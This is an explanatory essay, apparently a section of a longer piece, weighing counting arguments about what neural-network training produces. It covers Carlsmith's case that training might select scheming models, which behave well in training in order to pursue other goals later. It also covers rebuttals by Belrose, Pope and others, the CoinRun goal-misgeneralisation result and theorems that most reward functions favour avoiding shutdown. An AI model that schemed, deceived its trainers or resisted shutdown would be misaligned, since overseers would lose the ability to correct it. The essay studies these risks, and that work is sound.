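Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many parameters as the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, and nobody has a comparable account of a whole language model. Researchers have traced circuits for particular behaviours, but the rest of the computation remains unexplained. One such circuit, the induction head, uses attention to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Researchers have argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

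Large models may also contain several circuits for the same task. Zhong and colleagues found networks that run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues warn that if small networks really learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model might contain many of them at once. Finding one circuit would then be weak evidence that the model relies on it alone.

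Based on the circuits they have found, some researchers propose that deep learning succeeds because it is a workable form of program synthesis. On this view, training searches for short programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry this out, so training would have to approximate it.

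One of the main examples is a network trained on modular addition. A table of memorised answers and the rotation algorithm both fit the training pairs, but the network ends up with the rotation algorithm, which is more compact. Another example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responds to dog heads and takes input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also uses the same edge detectors to recognise many different objects, much as programs share subroutines.

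These examples show that training can produce solutions that resemble programs. The step to deep learning in general faces several objections:

- Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not occur without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The preference for a compact solution in their network therefore came partly from something they had added to training.
- Researchers publish the circuits they manage to understand. Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks solved the task in ways that nobody has explained, and some of those might look much less like programs.
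- Much of what a language model learns has no short program. The random biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, for example, can only be memorised.
- Solomonoff induction compares whole programs, while gradient descent makes small changes to continuous parameters. Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how the second process would approximate the first.

The sampling experiments described earlier give the hypothesis some support, since random networks are more likely to compute functions with short descriptions. But a network might still compute such a function in a roundabout way. The hypothesis is also hard to test without an agreed definition of a program in a neural network. It is a plausible reading of the best-understood cases, but the evidence so far does not establish it for large models.

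### Few methods, many versions

Repeated training on the tasks that researchers have examined closely seems to produce a few general methods, each in a very large number of versions. The evidence is best for modular addition, where quite different networks use the same kind of method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the rotation algorithm in a recurrent network and confirms by intervention that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

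*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn algorithms for modular addition similar to those ordinary transformers learn, despite having far fewer possible settings. In this case, the number of settings is a poor guide to the number of methods that training finds.

Networks trained on different operations can seem to use unrelated methods until someone finds the right way to describe them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds a few dominant frequencies in networks that add, but a different pattern in networks that multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses multiplication with discrete logarithms, which turn it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives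 their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Seen this way, multiplication may be another case of adding on a circle.

Almost all of these results come from small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, and most of those networks had reached perfect accuracy. Before grokking, the same networks had fitted their training pairs by memorising them, so how many methods researchers find also depends on when training stops. Nobody has trained a large language model many times and compared its algorithms in similar detail. Writing or conversation might allow many more methods than modular addition, because they have no single correct output and no short rule that covers every case.

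## Arguments from the count to learning and to goals

Some writers use the enormous number of possible networks to predict what training will produce, including what goals an advanced AI system would have. These arguments can mix three claims about a property X, and each claim needs different evidence:

- Some setting has X. One example is enough to prove this.
- Most settings have X. This needs a rule for measuring shares, because different rules can give different majorities.
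- Training will probably produce a network with X. This needs some knowledge of how likely training is to reach the settings with X and the settings without it.

Even if the overwhelming majority of parameter settings share a property, training may not produce a network with that property. Almost no random setting gives a working language model, as the estimate for Pythia 31M suggested, yet developers routinely train working ones.

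### Minds specified in a trillion bits

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, quotes a passage in which he argues that any claim about all of these minds has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", and that a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

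A trillion bits is no longer a remote figure, since Kimi K3's parameters take up about eleven times as much at 4 bits each.

The argument does not fully prove that even one possible mind has a given property. With so many possible minds, at least one would almost certainly have the property if each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of having it, but possible minds are not independent draws. For example, no setting of the two-input neuron computes XOR, and allowing finer steps between the weights would add more settings without changing that. The argument works better as a warning that anyone who claims all intelligent systems will be kind needs a reason that covers every case.

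The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim in 2012, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Gyges accepts this as roughly correct but objects to a later claim by Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system wants them) would do nothing that people find worthwhile. Yudkowsky's claim is about most utility functions, so it predicts the result of training only if training resembles random generation.

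### Large numbers against learning

Similar reasoning can seem to show that learning is impossible. Under the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

The 16 Boolean functions of two inputs illustrate the argument about learning. Suppose a learner sees the outputs for 00, 01 and 10 and has to predict the output for 11. Exactly two of the functions fit any given three outputs, and one of them outputs 0 for 11 while the other outputs 1. Averaged over all 16 functions, every method of prediction is therefore right half the time.

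That average gives every function equal weight. Suppose instead that the function comes from a random setting of the nine-parameter network, and that the three known outputs are all 0. Then 20,896 settings give 0 for the last input and about 400 give 1, so predicting 0 is right about 98 per cent of the time. The same 16 functions are still possible, but some are far more likely than others.

Gyges likewise argues that real problems resemble one another and so are not a random sample of all possible problems. He also cites proofs by Marcus Hutter and colleagues that the theorems fail under the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

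Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning no feasible amount of computation would be enough. To illustrate, they estimated that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges replies that a phone's autocorrect also has too many possibilities to check one by one, but works anyway because it doesn't check them all.

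This reply answers the inference from the number 10²⁷⁰, but it doesn't by itself refute the proof. Intractability proofs usually show that no efficient method solves every case of a problem, including the hardest. Refuting the conclusion about real AI systems would require showing that human conversation is not one of the hard cases, or that useful learning doesn't have to meet the standard used in the proof. Gyges's point that human behaviour has structure suggests how one might argue this, but he doesn't examine the proof's assumptions.

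### The counting argument for scheming

The most disputed argument of this kind concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith examines it at length in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023).

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period that is scored. A model that wants coins will do well. A model that wants to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the universe might also do well, if it understands that it is being trained and expects training to change its goal unless it performs well. It would collect coins so that it could pursue hydrogen later. Many other long-term goals could lead to the same behaviour.

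According to the strict counting argument, a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high rewards, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith describes this argument but does not rely on it, because gradient descent might favour one group over the other regardless of their sizes. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He admits this isn't especially principled, though he thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of the counting argument.

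Both versions assume a model that understands its training, can plan far ahead and has good reason to expect scheming to work. They address what goals such a model would have and do not estimate how likely developers are to build one.

Carlsmith also considers arguments about the path training takes. For example, training might give a model a long-term goal before the model understands its situation, and the model might later start scheming to protect that goal. This is more likely if many goals would lead to scheming, but it also depends on whether goals or understanding develop first, and a count of final models doesn't include that order.

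### A parody about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument for the false conclusion that training should be expected to select a network that overfits. The argument is that networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more networks that overfit.

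Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^(100,000,000) possible tables of answers. In an experiment by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, the training set had 992 problems. The number of tables that agree with all of them is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

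If all these tables were equally likely, each answer outside the training set would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. The chance of getting more than half of them right would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new sums. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

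The example refutes any general rule that training will probably produce whatever most functions that fit the data have in common. The poisoned networks described earlier show that networks can represent the bad solutions too, so the rule cannot be defended by claiming otherwise.

The hazy argument is harder to refute because its conclusion is only that a possibility should be taken seriously. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for overfitting would once have sounded just as reasonable, and experiments have shown that its conclusion is false.

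Carlsmith replies with the example of Bob, who ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who didn't know Bob's tastes would give a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose they then learn that Bob also went out for entertainment and chose golf, even though the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have predicted his entertainment badly, but it isn't clear that this should change the estimate for the restaurant.

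The reply is reasonable as long as nobody knows why Bob chose golf. If he avoids whatever is most common, his choice of golf is evidence about the restaurant too. Similarly, the failure of the overfitting argument is evidence about scheming if one feature of training explains both. The best-known candidate is a preference for simple functions. Carlsmith worries that this preference might also favour schemers, since they can have very simple goals.

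### Choosing a chord at random

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would predict that dice often balance on a corner. If we applied it to the two options "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give every event a probability of one half.

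A classic example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

| What is equally likely | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every position of the two ends on the circle | With a corner of the triangle at one end, the other end is on the arc between the other two corners, a third of the circle | 1/3 |
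| Every distance from the centre, up to the radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every position of the midpoint inside the circle | The midpoint is in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

All three calculations are correct, and each assumes that some feature of the chord is uniformly distributed. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. For instance, choosing the two ends by spinning a pointer twice gives a probability of 1/3.

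A prediction about the results of training has to use the probabilities that the training procedure produces. A count of goals, functions or parameter settings helps only as far as it approximates those probabilities. Goals are especially hard to count because they have no natural divisions. "Wants coins" could be one goal, or millions that differ in which coins are wanted and when.

Rejecting the principle altogether also causes problems. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it seems reasonable to give each inhabitant a probability of about one in a thousand, even though no one designed the town to make this true. Belrose and Pope don't offer an alternative rule for such cases.

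Defenders of counting arguments can also reply that the exact measure hardly matters, because goals compatible with human survival would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure not built to favor them. But saying "almost any measure" involves counting measures, which requires a rule for weighing them.

A property's rarity among possible algorithms is also weak evidence of how often a strong selection process will produce it. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Most such animals on Earth have legs because evolution favoured them. Nobody has yet shown whether training favours harmlessness as reliably in highly capable systems.

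### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. He thinks the argument should count parameter settings or algorithms instead, weighted by simplicity. It then no longer predicts overfitting.

For example, suppose we fit some data points that lie on a straight line, using programs of 1,000 bits. A program that computes the line might need 100 of those bits and ignore the rest, which leaves 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to write it. A program that memorises the points might need 400 bits to list them. The other 600 bits can make it do anything on new inputs, but that still gives only 2⁶⁰⁰ programs. So more programs compute the line, even though far more functions memorise the points.

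In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes explains why the same reasoning might favour schemers. A list of all the goals a system could have is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness. Equivalently, "The goal is" is a shorter instruction than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that leaves the goal unspecified and fills the gap with whatever bits happen to be there is simple and has many versions, so counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same measure.

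Byrnes also points out that a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will usually get some training problems wrong, but a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is. The training examples therefore don't eliminate any of the schemer's possible goals.

This is the best version of the counting argument, but its conclusion depends on how many bits it takes to specify helpfulness and scheming, which nobody has measured. Suppose that a helpful goal takes 50 bits to specify, while in a schemer those 50 bits can take any value. All else equal, schemers then outnumber helpful programs by 2⁵⁰ to one, or about 10¹⁵ to one. But a schemer also needs a way to decide when to cooperate and when to defect. If that takes 60 bits, helpful programs outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one.

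Byrnes accepts that counting is evidence against a network's ability to deceive and plan over the long term. He argues, however, that the question concerns powerful systems, which are assumed to have these abilities already. That assumption covers much of the extra machinery deception needs, though perhaps not all of it, because a model able to deceive might need more to do so consistently. He also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver must track both the truth and its story.

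### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a trillion-parameter model could save by having a simpler goal than honesty. If at most 1 per cent of the parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. Replacing honesty with a goal that needs only one parameter would then save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

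Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty too. The saving can come only from the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith therefore considers the advantage very small, though he regards the calculation as tentative.

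Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help because they free parameters for other tasks, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. In the random tanh networks described earlier, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's frequency at one weight scale. Carlsmith mentions both explanations but finds the one about freeing parameters more convincing.

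A very strong preference for simplicity might also lead a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins to want hydrogen, just because hydrogen was the simplest thing to want. Carlsmith doubts this. Most accounts of scheming predict a goal closer to the training task, such as acquiring gold over all time.

### Which measure describes training

The main reply to Hubinger and Byrnes is that no one has shown their measure describes how neural networks learn. A measure over programs ignores how long each program runs, whereas a single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers. Alex Turner, another critic of counting arguments, says a sound version would need to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to scheming. Hubinger is willing to count parameter settings but acknowledges that researchers do not understand them well enough to do this effectively.

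The sampling experiments suggest that it is better to count parameter settings than functions, since training on small tasks reached functions roughly in proportion to the share of random settings that implement them. Extending this result to scheming would require a reliable test for scheming and a sample of random networks capable of it. Such a sample is out of reach, given the odds of drawing even Pythia 31M at random. Nobody can currently measure what share of settings produce scheming, so the claim that most do is a conjecture.

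Belrose and Pope also argue that what is known about training counts against scheming. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

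Their evidence doesn't support a figure that low. A model that writes out intermediate steps can follow long chains of reasoning even if a single pass is shallow. Changing one word in a prompt can already change a language model's output completely, so a general preference for smooth functions does not rule out sharp changes in behaviour. Showing that the counting argument is unsound removes a reason to assign a high probability, but assigning a very low one requires separate evidence.

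### Whether a network has a place for a goal

The counting argument for scheming also tends to assume that a model stores its goal separately from the abilities it uses to pursue that goal. If so, one could put a different goal in the same place without changing anything else, and count the goals that fit.

The philosopher Michael Huemer restricts the principle of indifference to whatever is most fundamental in the explanation. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, this restriction would allow indifference between goals but not between behaviours, and the parody about addition would fail. Belrose and Pope respond that goals are better understood as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. They also argue that a separate, replaceable goal would be inefficient, because the model would have to store information that would be useful for every possible goal, not just its current one.

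They describe a hospital planner to show that an internal objective need not become the goal of the whole system. A language model proposes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough proposals, it might pick a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan would exploit an error in the classifier, but it would not be a plot to prevent lawsuits by taking over the hospital.

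The example shows that strong optimisation of an internal score doesn't have to produce scheming. But the system in it also fails badly at its job, so the example is not evidence that such systems are safe. Carlsmith objects that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, as when a person buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. An AI system that plans this way would have goals in a fairly strong sense, whether or not it stores them in one place.

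### Learning to go right

A small experiment gives some evidence about which unintended goals training produces. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay reports that the network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in about 2 per cent of the training levels, the problem disappeared.

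The first result supports the people who worry about unintended goals. The network did well in training even though it had learned something other than what its designers wanted, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level.

The second result is a problem for the counting argument. Even with the coin moved in a few levels, an enormous number of rules would still fit the training data, such as "get the coin unless the level has a certain arrangement of platforms that never appeared in training". Almost all of these rules are wrong, yet the network learned to find the coin. The wrong rule it originally learned was also simple, and a person could have predicted it from the training levels.

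The fix worked because the researchers knew which two things always occurred together and could separate them. Developers of a more capable system might not notice every such coincidence. Moving the coin also helped only because a network that always went right would then miss it and lose reward, whereas a schemer would go to the coin wherever it was. Byrnes accepts that the network in CoinRun was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment can't test the case that worries him most.

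In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a similar network that learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. He argues that such errors become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations, and that no known example comes close to a catastrophic goal. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it said no and explained why that would be a mistake. The answer shows that the model understood the task, but it is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a schemer would give the same answer.

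### What most goals would favour

Turner and colleagues tried to formalise a related claim in 2021. They proved that, in certain simplified environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown ends all further options, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions in those environments.

"Most" here refers to ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, in room A or in room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers one of the rooms in the other four.

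Thorstad reverses this majority by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 98 such states and the two rooms, 98 per cent of the arrangements put the highest reward in Dreamland. If the theorem predicts what agents do, developers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all really alike, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, and the same is true of the original result.

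His other example is a person who can help an old woman across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the person's values so that a crime ranks highest. But it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime, because those values come from upbringing and character rather than chance.

The analogy assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a decent person's, which many people who worry about AI would dispute. But it shows that predicting behaviour from the theorem requires an additional premise about training. Turner himself now considers this work an irrelevant counting argument.

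### The argument in a recent book

In a passage that Gyges quotes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges thinks such confidence makes sense only if they imagine something like a random draw from a vast space of minds. As further evidence, he cites an older page by Yudkowsky on the orthogonality thesis, which uses the number 2^(1,000,000) the way the 2008 essay used its trillion bits.

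That reading is plausible, but the wording alone can't prove that a count is their only reason. The book's website gives its reasoning in an answer to why an AI would pursue anything other than what it was trained to pursue. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the answer begins, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

On its own, that sentence applies equally to addition, where a vast number of tables fit the 992 training problems. The comment points out that it would also count against image classifiers and chatbots. Yet chatbots can follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction-following examples were in English. An argument for disaster must also include a reason why goals would generalise worse than these abilities.

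One possible reason is Byrnes's point that a schemer's goal never shows up in its training performance. Another is that a powerful system may face situations unlike any it was trained on. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had children, but it shaped human desires in conditions very different from modern ones, and South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022. Both reasons concern how training works and where its effects might fail, and neither becomes stronger as the number of possible minds grows.

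Gyges compares the counting argument to a creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution doesn't have to find each protein from scratch. The proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96 per cent alike, so a few changes to one can produce the other. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and train new ones largely on human writing, so the minds they are likely to produce are a small and unusual part of the space of possible minds.

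This is a good answer to the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't show that disaster is improbable. Starting from human data makes human concepts easy to learn, but human writing contains plenty of deception and cruelty. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a catastrophe. He argues that a sudden one is hard to imagine if developers take small steps and study each system before building the next, unless they badly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand the system.
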